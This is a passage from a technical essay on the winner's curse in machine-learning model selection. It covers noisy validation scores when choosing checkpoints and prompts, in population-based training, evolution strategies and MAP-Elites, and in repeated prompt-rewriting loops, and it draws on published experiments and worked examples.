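| 16 | 800 | 2 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 200 | 0 | 6.2 | 0 | 6.2 | 0 |
| 16 | 200 | 4 | 9.4 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 200 | 8 | 15.4 | 12.9 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

Adding candidates increases both errors, but it also increases the real lead. A developer who goes from 4 checkpoints to 100 ends up with a less accurate score and, on average, a better model. Adding items reduces both errors, but under a fixed budget it leaves room for fewer candidates. Plant breeders face the same tradeoff, and *Strengthening Public Breeding Pipelines by Emphasizing Quantitative Genetics Principles* recommends raising heritability through more replication and selection intensity through more candidates. With 3,200 evaluations and a real spread of 2 points, 4 checkpoints on 800 items each give a real lead of 1.5 points, 8 on 400 give 1.8, 16 on 200 give 1.7, and 64 on 50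 give 1.3. The lead changes little near the optimum but shrinks when the items are spread very thinly.

Inflation is greatest and selection loss is zero when all the checkpoints are equally good. As the real spread grows, selection loss rises, then falls once the differences are large enough to detect despite the noise. It peaks at 0.30 × κe, when s is about 0.8 times e. In the example, that peak is 1.9 points, while inflation can reach 6.2.

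*Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three alternatives whose true values are equally spaced. When the true values are equal, each alternative has the top estimate a third of the time, and the top estimate is too high by 0.85 standard errors on average. When neighbouring values are one standard error apart, the best alternative has the top estimate 73% of the time, but that estimate is still too high by 0.54 standard errors on average. At a spacing of two standard errors, these figures are 92% and 0.21. The original paper reported 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in the simulation, so the bias shrinks more slowly with spacing than it first appeared.

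Hu and Tang's experiments with GEPA show how far apart the two errors can be. GEPA is a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and returns the version with the best validation score. The candidates were therefore prompts, and the model's weights stayed the same. Hu and Tang ran it five times with 16 validation items on Banking77, a task of sorting customers' messages to a bank into 77 categories. On average, the returned prompt's validation score exceeded its held-out accuracy by 24.6 points. Yet the best held-out score among the prompts they checked was only 1.8 points higher than the returned prompt's. They checked about a quarter of the prompts GEPA had found, so they may have missed a better one. On the other hand, the best of a dozen held-out scores is itself a winner and probably somewhat too high. Neither correction seems likely to close a gap of more than 20 points. (GEPA also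 consults the same 16 items throughout its search, which adds to the inflation.)

### Why the top scorer can still be the right choice

Under the model, a checkpoint's expected merit, given all the scores, is

group average + reliability × (score − group average).

The reliability is the same for every checkpoint, so this calculation pulls all the scores towards the average without changing their order. The checkpoint with the highest score therefore also has the highest expected merit, and a developer who knows only the scores can't do better on average than to choose it. If the group averages 50%, a winner that scored 57% may have an expected merit of only 52%, but a checkpoint in 11th place with 49% would then have an expected merit just below 50%.

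This only shows that the top scorer is the best bet within the group. Its real lead of 1.7 points is over the average candidate, but in practice the alternative is usually the last checkpoint of the run. If training was still improving the model, that checkpoint was probably better than average, which may partly explain why Chang and colleagues' selected checkpoints barely beat the final ones. An incumbent may also be better than most of the candidates proposed to replace it, in which case even the best of them could be worse than the incumbent.

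### Errors that the candidates share

The worked example treats the noise in each score as independent, but checkpoints scored on the same items share some of that noise. Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect with two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the analyst picks it. If the errors always agree, the chosen estimate is too high only 50% of the time, and the optimizer's curse disappears.

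To allow for this, we can divide the noise into a part that all the checkpoints share and a part that each has to itself. Only the second part affects who wins, so it replaces e in the formulas for the two leads and the selection loss. It is easy to estimate. If two equally good checkpoints get different results on a share q of the items, then

variance of each checkpoint's own noise = q / (2n).

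Suppose any two of the 16 checkpoints disagree on 20% of the 200 items. The noise specific to each checkpoint is then 2.2 points instead of 3.5. With a real spread of 2 points, the measured lead falls from 7.2 to 5.3 points, and the real lead rises from 1.7 to 2.4 because the reliability is now 44%. The selection loss falls from 1.8 to 1.2 points, so the first version of the example is too pessimistic for checkpoints that mostly agree. The winning score still includes the noise that all the checkpoints share, which has a standard error of 2.7 points. This shared noise averages zero over all possible selection sets, so it adds nothing to the expected inflation, but it could raise or lower the score by several points on the one set a developer has.

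Testing checkpoints on the same items does not change how quickly the winner's curse shrinks as the number of items, n, grows. de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, prove that for equally good models with normal noise, the number of extra answers the winner gets right by luck grows with √n, whatever the correlations between the models. In the example with independent noise, the winner of 16 equal checkpoints gets about 12 extra answers right by luck on 200 items and 25 on 800, so the boost to its score falls from 6.2 to 3.1 points.

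Checkpoints from one run are a harder case, because some pairs are more alike than others. Two checkpoints 25 steps apart have nearly the same weights and make many of the same mistakes, while the first and last of the run may have little in common. Thirty-one consecutive checkpoints therefore offer fewer chances for a lucky high score than 31 unrelated models would. But their true merits are also closer together, so the reliability could be higher or lower. High scores from several neighbours don't confirm one another as scores from separate models might, since the same test items may have happened to favour them all.

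The preprint *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) reports a strong effect of this kind among prompts. Pools of 105 to 111 candidates behaved like roughly 1.5 to 3.5 independent draws, and a correction that treated every candidate as independent overshot so far that it did worse than no correction. But a developer can't simply use this smaller number as K. On Subj, one of the three tasks, the score of the best of 100 prompts on 100 items was inflated by 8.8 points. For three or four independent draws, κ is about 1, and a score on 100 right-or-wrong items has a standard error of at most 5 points, so the formula gives an inflation of at most about 5 points.

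### Unequal noise and unusual candidates

The top scorer may not have the highest expected merit if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose the group average is 50%, true merit has a standard deviation of 2 points, and a developer has scored checkpoint A at 56% on 50 items and checkpoint B at 55% on 800. A's score has a reliability of 7%, so we expect it to keep only 7% of its 6-point lead over the average, which puts its expected merit at 50.4%. B's score has a reliability of 56%, so its expected merit is 52.8%, and B is the better choice despite its lower score. This easily happens when a developer gives promising checkpoints a longer evaluation and then compares all the checkpoints in one list.

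*Optimizing selection based on BLUPs or BLUEs in multiple sets of genotypes* describes the same restriction in breeding, where the breeder's equation strictly applies only to selection within a single population. Checkpoints from different recipes are like separate populations, so each score should be judged against the average for its own recipe. Differences in accuracy matter much less, because on a fixed number of right-or-wrong items, the noise at 60% accuracy is only 2% smaller than at 50%.

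The assumption that true merits follow a bell curve can fail more seriously. Suppose 15 of the 16 checkpoints are equally good and the other, damaged in training, is 20 points worse. The standard deviation of their true merits is 4.8 points, which would imply a reliability of 65% and a real lead of 6.9 points. But the 15 good checkpoints are each only 1.25 points above the average, so no choice can have a larger real lead. The damaged checkpoint accounts for almost all of the spread and had no chance of winning. A developer should therefore set aside any obviously broken checkpoint before calculating s. Conversely, if one checkpoint is far better than the rest, its lead may be many times the standard error, and a reliability that fits the ordinary checkpoints will discount that lead far too much.

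### A test on candidate prompts

Hu and Tang tested the model on data from Qwen language models that rewrote their own instructions, usually four versions at a time. They scored every version on 600 held-out items, then set aside n of those items as a small selection set. In each batch, they picked the version that scored best on the selection set and compared its lead over the batch average there with its lead on the remaining items. They did this for 200 random splits in each of nine settings, with n from 8 to 256. The settings differed in the language model, the task and the software that ran it.

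The ratio of the real lead to the measured one should equal the reliability. Predictions of this ratio that assumed normal distributions were off by 0.064 on average. They tended to be too high where a few rewrites were disastrous, for the reason given in the damaged-checkpoint example. Using the actual distribution of true differences instead cut the average error to 0.034.

With 16 selection items, the real lead was between 1% and 51% of the measured one. The formula predicts such a wide range because the real spread within a batch differed so much between settings. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it was 0.6 points on Banking77 and 7.1 points on TREC, a task of classifying questions by the kind of answer they call for. If each candidate's noise were 7 points on both tasks, which is plausible for 16 items, the reliabilities would be about 1% and 51%.

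This is good evidence for the form of the equation but weaker evidence that a developer could forecast with it. Hu and Tang took the spread and the noise from the same held-out data they used to check the prediction. When they estimated both from the selection scores alone, using only what a developer would have had at that point in the run, the average error rose to 0.10. That figure is an average over many runs and subsets of items. With 16 items, the estimate from a single run had a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21.

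The equation should also apply to checkpoints, because the arithmetic is the same whether the candidates are prompts or weights. The percentages may differ, since rewriting an instruction can change a model's behavior more abruptly than another 25 steps of training. Results from batches of four also provide little evidence about whether the equation holds for the best of 50 correlated checkpoints.

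A developer can estimate the reliability for a group of checkpoints by subtracting the variance of each checkpoint's own noise from the variance of the scores, which leaves the real variance, and dividing the result by the variance of the scores. If 16 scores have a standard deviation of 3 points and the checkpoints' own noise has a standard deviation of 2.2, the real variance is about 9 − 5 = 4. That gives a real spread of 2 points and a reliability of 4/9, or 44%. But a variance calculated from 16 scores has a standard error of more than a third of its value, and one standard error either way gives a reliability between 12% and 59%.

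## Noisy selection in population-based and evolutionary training

A developer who picks a checkpoint after training makes one noisy decision. Population-based training (PBT) makes such decisions throughout training, and each one affects which weights receive further training. Evolutionary methods base all of training on comparisons between noisy scores.

### How PBT works

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced the method at DeepMind. They trained between 10 and 80 models in parallel and ran the same loop for each member of the population:

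1. **Train.** The member trains for a while with its own hyperparameters.
2. **Evaluate.** The program scores its current weights.
3. **Exploit.** If the score is low compared with the others, the member discards its weights and hyperparameters and copies those of a better-scoring member.
4. **Explore.** The program changes the copied hyperparameters, for example by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2, and training continues.

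When training ends, PBT returns the member with the highest score.

In PBT's exploit step, noise can make an unlucky member lose good weights or let a lucky one spread mediocre weights. Suppose a large population has a real spread of 2 points, each score has independent noise of 3.5 points, and the bottom 20% copy the top 20%. The two groups' scores then differ by 11.3 points on average, but their true merits differ by only 2.8. About one copy in seven replaces a better model with a worse one. Copying still raises the population's average merit, but more slowly than it would without this noise.

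PBT scores each member again after more training, so a lucky score usually doesn't protect a member for long. A copy can inherit some of the luck, though, if every evaluation uses the same items. Luck in training lasts longer because it stays in the weights. For example, a reinforcement-learning agent may find a useful strategy by chance while exploring, and Jaderberg and colleagues see the quick benefit to the whole population as an advantage of PBT.

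Hyperparameters are harder to judge because PBT copies them along with the weights. If a member with a learning rate of 0.001 gets a lucky score, its learning rate spreads too, even if 0.0005 would have worked better. After a few rounds, most of the population may be using a rate close to 0.001, which can look like evidence that this rate works best. One way to check is to train a new model from scratch with the hyperparameters that PBT found.

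Haziza, Rapin and Synnaeve (2020), in *Population Based Training for Data Augmentation and Regularization in Speech Recognition*, tried a version of this. They retrained their baseline speech model with PBT's final data-augmentation settings, and it did much worse than both the PBT model and the original baseline. They conclude that the benefit came from changing the settings during training. That is plausible, since the PBT run started with weak augmentation and gradually strengthened it, but replaying the whole schedule would have been a better test.

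Another approach uses more than one member's score to choose hyperparameters. Population-based bandits, which Parker-Holder, Desai and colleagues (2021) extend in *Tuning Mixed Input Hyperparameters on the Fly for Efficient Population Based AutoRL*, fit a statistical model to the gains that the whole population has recorded so far. The model treats each measured gain as the true gain plus noise, so one lucky result has less influence. But the lowest scorers still copy the weights of the highest scorers.

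### Three rules for copying

Jaderberg and colleagues used three exploit rules. In t-test selection, a member picks another at random and copies it only if the other has a higher average score over its last 10 episodes (complete attempts at the task) and the difference passes Welch's t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages. In truncation selection, a member in the bottom 20% copies a random member of the top 20%. In a binary tournament, a member picks another at random and copies it if its score is higher by any amount.

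The rules behave very differently when all the members are equally good and their scores differ only by luck. The table assumes fresh, independent noise in every round and a two-sided 5% significance level for the t-test. The last column shows the average time until all 45 members of a population descend from a single original member.

| Exploit rule | Members that copy another in each round | Rounds until one lineage remains |
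|---|---|---|
| T-test | 2.5% | well over 1,000 |
| Truncation | 20% | about 150 |
| Binary tournament | 50% | about 90 |

The t-test is the most conservative, but it misses many real differences. With 10 episodes per model, it detects a difference 80% of the time only if the true mean rewards differ by at least about 1.3 standard deviations of a single episode's reward. Truncation selection copies the same share of the population whether or not the scores are informative.

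The published comparison tested only truncation and the binary tournament, using generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce realistic images. Truncation did slightly better. Jaderberg and colleagues recommend it as a robust choice but say the effect of the exploit rule needs more study.

Haziza and colleagues modified the tournament to preserve diversity. They ranked recent models by their losses and replaced a model with a randomly chosen opponent only if the opponent ranked at least 25 percentile points higher. Among equally good models, this would cut the share replaced from 50% to 28%. They found that the change made training more robust, because some models that had lagged became better later.

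### How one lineage takes over

Copying can only reduce the number of original members that still have descendants. When Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for their GANs and Atari agents, all the final models in each tree descended from a single initial model.

We can't tell from the tree alone whether this ancestor was better than the other original models. The GAN population had 45 members and about 200 opportunities to copy, and the table shows that luck alone would usually leave one lineage after about 150 of these, an effect population geneticists call genetic drift. Real differences in merit make the takeover faster and favour better lineages, so the ancestor may have been good.

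PBT needs variety. If a lucky member's descendants take over, the population loses models that might have improved more later, along with their hyperparameters. Smaller populations are more vulnerable. With truncation selection and no real differences between members, one lineage would take over a population of 10 in about 30 rounds and a population of 80 in about 270.

The Atari results, from three repetitions of each experiment, fit this pattern. With 10 members, PBT scored 1,511 on Amidar against 1,742 for random search, which trains the same number of models without copying. On Ms. Pac-Man it scored 5,509 against 5,635. With 80 members, PBT beat random search by 3,018 to 2,055 on Amidar and by 9,001 to 6,506 on Ms. Pac-Man. Jaderberg and colleagues attribute the weaker results with 10 members to PBT's greediness, which can trap a small population in a mediocre solution. They didn't test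 how much noisy scores contributed.

### Selecting on one score and reporting another

PBT ends by choosing the model with the top score, so it is subject to the winner's curse. The standard measure in the GAN experiments was the Inception score, which is high if a separate image classifier is confident about each generated picture and the pictures cover many classes. As a precaution against the winner's curse, Jaderberg and colleagues selected models with a small classifier trained on CIFAR pictures and reported results with the usual classifier, trained on the larger ImageNet collection.

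| | Best model without PBT | PBT, truncation | PBT, binary tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR Inception score (used for selection) | 6.38 | 6.80 | 6.77 |
| ImageNet Inception score of the selected model | 6.45 | 6.89 | 6.74 |
| Highest ImageNet score of any model during training | 6.48 | 7.02 | 6.81 |

The improvement from PBT was about the same on both measures (0.42 and 0.44 with truncation), so PBT didn't only improve the score used for selection. Reporting the highest ImageNet score seen during training would have raised the result from 6.89 to 7.02. Part of that difference may be real, because PBT may have discarded a better model, but the highest of so many scores also reflects luck.

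The translation experiment used one year's test sentences to select models and another year's to report results. PBT raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 23.71 to 24.23 on the selection sentences and from 22.30 to 22.65 on the others. The gain shrank from 0.52 to 0.35. Selection could explain the smaller gain, but so could a difference in difficulty between the two sets.

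### Judging a model by its successors

A score can also mislead PBT when it contains almost no noise. Lowering the learning rate usually improves accuracy straight away, so PBT copies the members that lower it early. But good training schedules often keep the rate high for longer because this produces a better final model.

Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, changed what PBT measures. Their method, FIRE PBT, divides the population into groups. One group competes on current accuracy as before. In the others, a member's fitness depends on how well its successors learn:

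1. A separate worker, called an evaluator, copies the member's weights.
2. The evaluator continues training with the hyperparameters of the best member in the next group down, which is usually further along in lowering its learning rate.
3. The program compares the evaluator's learning curve with those of other evaluators, over stretches where they start from similar accuracy. The member whose successor improves faster gets the higher fitness.
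4. If the evaluator is improving faster than the member whose hyperparameters it borrowed, that member copies the evaluator's weights.

"Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training" (FIRE PBT) reports five ImageNet classification experiments per method, each with 50 models, and the results of training a new network from scratch with each schedule they found. Average test accuracy was 71.7% with the PBT schedules, 76.5% with the FIRE PBT schedules and 76.6% with a hand-tuned schedule. Sampling noise can't explain PBT's shortfall, because the selection set had 10,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 0.4 points. PBT measured current accuracy well but chose models with poor prospects for further improvement.

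Comparing curves also bases each decision on more measurements. In the last step, the program compares the evaluator's accuracy with its target's at matching points and requires a p-value below 0.01 from a binomial test. The test treats the points as independent, but neighbouring points on a curve come from almost the same weights and the same images, so the true false-alarm rate is probably higher than 1%.

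FIRE PBT's results for different population sizes show a hint of the winner's curse. With 22, 36 and 50 workers, its top validation accuracy rose from 80.07% to 80.36% to 80.59%, while the same networks' test accuracy was 76.17%, 76.43% and 76.06%. These differences are small compared with the variation between experiments, but better validation scores from a larger population clearly don't guarantee a better model. The gap of about 4 points between validation and test accuracy is not evidence of inflation, because the hand-tuned runs had a similar gap and the two sets of images came from different sources.

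### PBT for language models

*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, 2026) applied PBT to reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The researchers used their method, PBPT, to train eight copies of a Qwen3.5 model with 4 or 9 billion parameters, and compared it with eight independent runs that used the same amount of computing. They tested on four benchmarks: Enigmata (logic puzzles), Nemotron (mathematics, science, programming and instruction following), Gaia2 (personal-assistant tasks) and AppWorld (everyday tasks that the model completes by writing code).

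The validation sets were small because evaluation took processor time away from training. They contained 229 tasks for Enigmata, 512 for Nemotron, 153 for Gaia2 and 55 for AppWorld, with two responses to each task. At 75% accuracy, the standard error of one score would be between 2.0 and 2.9 percentage points on Enigmata and between 4.1 and 5.8 on AppWorld, depending on how much of the noise comes from sampling responses rather than from sampling tasks.

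Xu, Petrenko and colleagues knew that the scores were noisy and wrote a stricter copying rule than the original PBT rules. After each evaluation, a learner compares its score with the others' scores at the same accumulated running time. Matching the time prevents a learner from looking better only because it has used more computing. With eight learners, the rule works as follows:

- The top six learners continue unchanged.
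- Each of the bottom two copies another learner's weights if it trails the best score by more than a threshold. The threshold is one standard deviation of the eight scores or 5% of the best score, whichever is larger.
- If the gap is smaller but still exceeds a lower threshold, the learner keeps its weights and only changes its hyperparameters.

When a learner copies a donor's weights, it also takes each of the donor's hyperparameters with probability one half, and some hyperparameters then change at random. This weakens the link between lucky weights and the settings that came with them.

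### How much noise gets past the threshold

If eight learners all have a true merit of 75% and each is scored once on 229 independent tasks, the standard error of each score is 2.9 points. The highest and lowest of eight normal draws differ by 2.85 standard errors on average, so the highest and lowest scores would typically be about 8 points apart.

In practice the learners answer the same tasks, so they share some of the noise. If any two disagree on 20% of the tasks, the expected gap falls to about 6 points. A second response to each task could lower it to about 4 points if all the disagreement came from randomness in the responses.

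The best score would be 78% or 79%, so 5% of it is also about 4 points. Under most of these assumptions, the lowest scorer would usually copy another learner even though nothing was wrong with it. The standard-deviation condition doesn't help, because the best and worst of eight scores always differ by well over one standard deviation. The 5% condition can help, but it doesn't depend on the number of tasks. On AppWorld's 55 tasks, with the same 20% disagreement, equal learners would typically differ by 9 to 12 points, but the threshold would still be about 4.

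Reusing old scores adds another source of luck. A learner that needs new weights can copy one of the current leaders, or one of up to ten earlier checkpoints whose scores matched or beat the current best. Keeping the earlier checkpoints protects the population if all its members deteriorate. But once true merit levels off, the highest scores ever recorded will tend to belong to lucky checkpoints, and those scores remain stored for the whole run.

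The Enigmata run with tuned settings included 82 replacements. Among eight equal learners, one lineage takes over after about 50 random replacements on average. The final population is therefore probably made up of variations on one model, or perhaps a few, rather than eight separate attempts.

### What PBPT achieved

The table gives test accuracy (task completion for AppWorld), averaged over the last 20% of training. "Best by validation" means the learner with the highest average validation score over that period, so much of the response noise had averaged out before the choice.

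| Benchmark | Average of eight, independent | Average of eight, PBPT | Best by validation, independent | Best by validation, PBPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata, tuned settings | 75.40 | 77.59 | 78.00 | 78.12 |
| Enigmata, poor settings | 40.87 | 76.40 | 45.86 | 76.74 |
| Nemotron | 49.28 | 60.57 | 56.81 | 62.03 |
| AppWorld, normal | 76.99 | 84.73 | 78.47 | 86.90 |
| AppWorld, challenge | 56.83 | 63.18 | 68.35 | 64.24 |

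PBPT has the higher average in every row. But a developer who needs only one model would run eight and keep the best, so the last two columns are more relevant. On Enigmata with tuned settings, PBPT's advantage is 2.2 points on average but 0.1 between the best models, which is negligible on a test of 998 tasks. On AppWorld's challenge tasks, the best independent run beats the best PBPT learner by 4 points.

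The benefit was greatest where independent runs failed. With poor starting settings on Enigmata, these runs improved at first and then deteriorated, while the PBPT learners kept improving. Copying alone, with no changes to hyperparameters, reached 70.07%, so most of the gain came from replacing failing models. A small validation set is enough to identify those models, because an error of 3 or even 6 points rarely changes the decision when one learner scores 40% and another 70%.

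On Nemotron, changing hyperparameters without copying weights reached only 52.19%, which again suggests that copying weights produced much of the improvement. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues also trained eight new models with a typical set of PBPT's final hyperparameters. These models did better than the original independent runs but worse than PBPT.

Copying also made the learners so similar that they could hardly be ranked by their validation scores. The AppWorld learner with the lowest validation average scored 67.15% on the challenge tasks, while the one with the highest scored 64.24%. In a Nemotron experiment with the 9-billion-parameter model, the corresponding figures were 64.0% and 64.1%. Selection loss is small in a population like this because the learners are about equally good, but the winning validation score can still be inflated.

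### How many populations did they run?

The eight independent runs provide eight samples of what ordinary training can produce, but the eight PBPT learners copy one another, so together they provide only one sample for PBPT. In the 9-billion-parameter experiment, the standard deviation across learners was 0.6 points for PBPT and 3.4 for independent training. The PBPT learners ended up alike, but their small spread doesn't measure how much a second PBPT population would have differed from the first.

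Xu, Petrenko and colleagues report only one repeat, apart from variants of the method. It was on Nemotron with the smaller model, and the two populations averaged 60.57% and 59.76%. Two runs give only a rough idea of the variation, but independent training averaged 49.28%, so the improvement on Nemotron is very unlikely to be luck. The 35-point improvement on Enigmata with poor settings is also very unlikely to be luck. The 2.2-point improvement with tuned settings comes from a single population and needs repeating.

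PBPT could also change the temperature at which it evaluated each learner, so part of a gain might have come from generating answers differently. With the temperature fixed on Nemotron, PBPT averaged 58.60% and kept most of the improvement.

A comparison of population sizes on Enigmata needs more caution. The highest single test score was 79.36% with 8 learners and 80.96% with 16. Doubling the number of learners roughly doubles the number of scores, which would raise the maximum by about 0.3 points by chance. That would explain only part of the 1.6-point difference, but there was only one run of each size.

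### Averaging instead of copying a winner

Evolution strategies, an older family of methods, can cope with noise in a different way. The versions that researchers now use on language models have one parent model. The program creates N offspring by adding small random changes to all the parent's parameters, scores each one, moves the parent a little in a weighted average of the N random directions, and discards the offspring. Each direction's weight is its offspring's z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the score lies above or below the mean, so directions that led to below-average scores count negatively.

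Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, explain why averaging works. Suppose that merit changes linearly with the weights, so that one direction improves it fastest (the gradient). Each random change has a small component along this direction and a very large component sideways, which is useless. When the program averages N directions, the useful components add up and the sideways ones partly cancel:

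expected useful movement = α

typical sideways movement = α × √( (d − 1) / N ),

where α is the step size and d is the number of weights in the model. The useful movement doesn't depend on N, while the sideways movement shrinks with its square root.

Noisy scores are easy to add to this model. The real spread s is now the standard deviation of the offspring's true merits, and e is again the noise in one score. Part of each z-score is then luck, and the expected useful movement falls to α times the square root of the reliability, s²/(s² + e²). The ratio of useful to sideways movement is

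√reliability × √N / √(d − 1).

If the program instead moves only in the direction of the best-scoring offspring, the winner's-curse factor κ for N candidates replaces √N in this ratio. With 30 offspring, √N is 5.5 and κ is 2.0, so averaging gives a ratio about 2.7 times higher. With 1,000 offspring, √N is 31.6 and κ is only 3.2. Noise reduces both ratios by the same factor. Averaging is better because it uses the information in all the scores, whereas picking a winner discards most of it.

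The model also indicates how to spend a fixed budget. Suppose the program can afford B evaluations and uses m of them on each offspring, so N = B/m and the noise variance falls to e²/m. The square of the ratio is then proportional to

B s² / (m s² + e²),

which is largest when m is as small as possible. It is therefore better to create more offspring than to re-evaluate the same ones, though the difference is slight when noise dominates. This is the reverse of the situation when choosing one checkpoint to keep, where spreading the items too thinly makes the choice worse.

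### Improving when every offspring is worse

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies with 30 offspring to fine-tune models with up to 8 billion parameters. On Countdown, which asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 31.2% to 66.8%, while the best of three reinforcement-learning setups reached 55.1%. Researchers had previously assumed that large models needed thousands of offspring, and *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) credits these results with overturning that assumption.

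Qiu and colleagues generated every answer at temperature zero so that differences between offspring would come from their weights, although a server's batching can still change some answers. *EA4LLM* (2025) scores all the offspring in a round on the same random subset of items, so subtracting the average score removes the noise they share.

In similar training runs, Dailey and colleagues found that for long stretches all 30 offspring scored worse than their parent, yet the parent kept improving. They observed this with language models on Sudoku and Countdown, and with a small image classifier. Training would have stopped if the program had kept an offspring only when it beat the parent, as some older methods do.

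Their explanation is that a random change to billions of weights does damage whichever direction it takes. Because the changes are all almost the same size, they do roughly the same damage. This cancels out when the program compares the offspring with one another, leaving the small difference between better and worse directions. To check this, they tested 300 directions with both small and large changes, and the scores were positively correlated in most cases.

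With smaller changes, more offspring beat the parent, but training made much less progress. This fits the formula, since smaller changes produce a smaller real spread and therefore less reliable scores. Moving the parent towards the best of the 30 offspring, with the step scaled down to the size of a normal update, improved the parent less than averaging did. All these comparisons use scores on the 800 training problems, so they show that averaging optimizes better, but not necessarily that the final model does better on new problems.

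### Lucky elites

Sampling noise causes the most lasting errors when a program stores a high score and never measures it again. This can happen in quality-diversity algorithms, which search for a varied collection of good solutions, such as different ways for a robot to walk. The best known, MAP-Elites, sorts solutions into cells by their behavior and keeps the top scorer in each cell, called its elite. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) and *Enhancing MAP-Elites with Multiple Parallel Evolution Strategies* (2023) both describe how "lucky" solutions keep out better ones when each solution is evaluated only once.

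If 100 equally good solutions have competed for a cell, the elite's stored score is too high by about 2.5 standard errors. A new solution that is truly better by one standard error has less than a one-in-ten chance of beating that score. If the program re-evaluated the elite for each challenge and used only the new score, the better solution would win about 76% of the time.

*A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms* (2020) measured the effect on controllers for groups of robots. A search with one evaluation per solution filled 2,937 cells, but only 823 solutions (28%) remained after 20 new evaluations of each. Some were lost because noisy behavior measurements had put them in the wrong cells. A search with five evaluations per solution filled 1,957 cells, and 857 solutions remained after re-evaluation. The first search had initially filled 50% more cells, but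 both ended with about the same number of solutions.

The simplest remedy is to evaluate every solution several times before storing it, but most of those evaluations go to solutions that were never going to win. *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (2020) describes a rule from Justesen and colleagues that needs fewer evaluations. A challenger replaces an elite only if it still scores higher after being evaluated as many times as the elite, and each time a challenger loses, the elite is evaluated again. If an elite was stored because of a lucky score, its average therefore falls as challengers arrive. A developer can likewise rescore an incumbent checkpoint whenever a new candidate challenges it, and PBPT could do the same with the old checkpoints in its donor pool.

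## What repeated selection on the same evaluation items does

Many developers choose checkpoints by comparing each new candidate with the incumbent (the version they currently keep) and adopting it if it scores higher. The outcome after many rounds depends on whether they draw new evaluation items each time or reuse the same ones.

### Drift with fresh items

Suppose each round produces four candidates, all truly 2 points worse than the incumbent. The developer scores all five versions on 200 fresh items, and any two versions disagree on 20% of them. At least one candidate will outscore the incumbent in about 54% of rounds. When that happens, the measured gain averages 2.3 points, while the real change is a loss of 2. After ten rounds, the developer will have recorded five or six improvements adding up to about 12 points, and the model will be about 11 points worse.

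Every step is recorded as a gain because the loop adopts a candidate only when sampling noise in its favor exceeds the harm it does. When the noise is unfavorable, the loop rejects the candidate, but earlier losses remain. Hu and Tang show that when all candidates do the same harm, the expected loss per round is that harm times the probability of adopting one. With 800 items, the probability in the example falls to about 26%. With 16 candidates instead of four, it rises to about 78%. Extra candidates help when some of them are really better, but here they only raise the chance that noise makes a harmful one look like an improvement.

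Real candidates differ in quality, so selection also finds some improvements. But when Hu and Tang's language models rewrote their own instructions, most of the rewrites were harmful. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of them improved on the incumbent, depending on the model and task.

When single decisions from these runs were replayed with fresh items, the average decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points with 16 items and raised it by 0.50 points with 128. With 16 items, the loop adopted a rewrite in 44% of decisions, and 58% of the adopted rewrites were harmful.

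### Lock-in with reused items

If the items stay the same, the incumbent keeps the luck that helped it win and is harder to replace, which Hu and Tang call lock-in. Suppose its score on the 200 items is 4 points too high, and the candidates' luck is unrelated to the incumbent's. A candidate that is truly 3 points better has a 33% chance of winning, compared with 83% on fresh items. A candidate that is truly 2 points worse has a 0.4% chance, compared with 26% on fresh items.

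Lock-in therefore makes both good and bad candidates less likely to replace the incumbent. If one candidate in ten is 3 points better and the rest are 2 points worse, testing one candidate on fresh items lowers true merit by 0.23 points on average, while testing it on the reused items raises true merit by 0.09. If half the candidates are better, lock-in cuts the average improvement from 0.98 to 0.49 points. Lock-in weakens or disappears if candidates inherit the incumbent's lucky answers.

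Hu and Tang's measurements fit this account but don't settle its net effect. In loops that reused 16 items, the scores overstated the gains of rewrites adopted in the first round by 9.1 points on average, almost exactly what a model of one-off selection predicted. Rewrites adopted later had to beat an incumbent that had already won on the same items. The scores overstated their gains by 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 the model would have predicted on fresh items, so later rewrites seem to have needed more real merit to win.

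It is harder to tell how many real improvements the loops missed. In runs with 256 selection items, only 1.7% of the candidates in rounds 11 to 20 outscored the incumbent on the selection set, but 16% did so on the held-out items. Only 2.3% beat it by more than 1.8 points on the held-out items, about one standard error, so most of the held-out gains could be missed improvements or just noise.

One small experiment on TREC compared loops that used fresh items with loops that reused the same items, with 64 items and three runs of each. The fresh-item loops adopted 33 rewrites and gained 14.4 points of held-out accuracy, while the reused-item loops adopted 16 and gained 21.3 points. This suggests that lock-in did more good than harm, but the fresh-item loops also had fewer usable candidates per round (2.3 against 3.1).

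### A pre-registered study

Hu and Tang then ran a larger study, for which they wrote down the design and five hypotheses beforehand. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters started with a one-sentence instruction. In each of 20 rounds, the model was given four of its mistakes and wrote four new versions of the instruction. The version that scored highest on the selection set replaced the current instruction if it scored better. The mistakes came from a separate pool of items, so the selection set affected the search only by determining which version was kept.

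The study covered four combinations of model and task, with eight seeds for each size of selection set. Besides TREC and Banking77, the tasks included GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The table gives the average real gain, measured on 600 new held-out items, and the inflation of the final instruction's score, both in points.

| Model and task | Real gain with 16 / 64 / 256 items | Inflation with 16 / 64 / 256 items |
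|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 / 18.5 / 24.2 | 17.3 / 8.0 / 1.4 |
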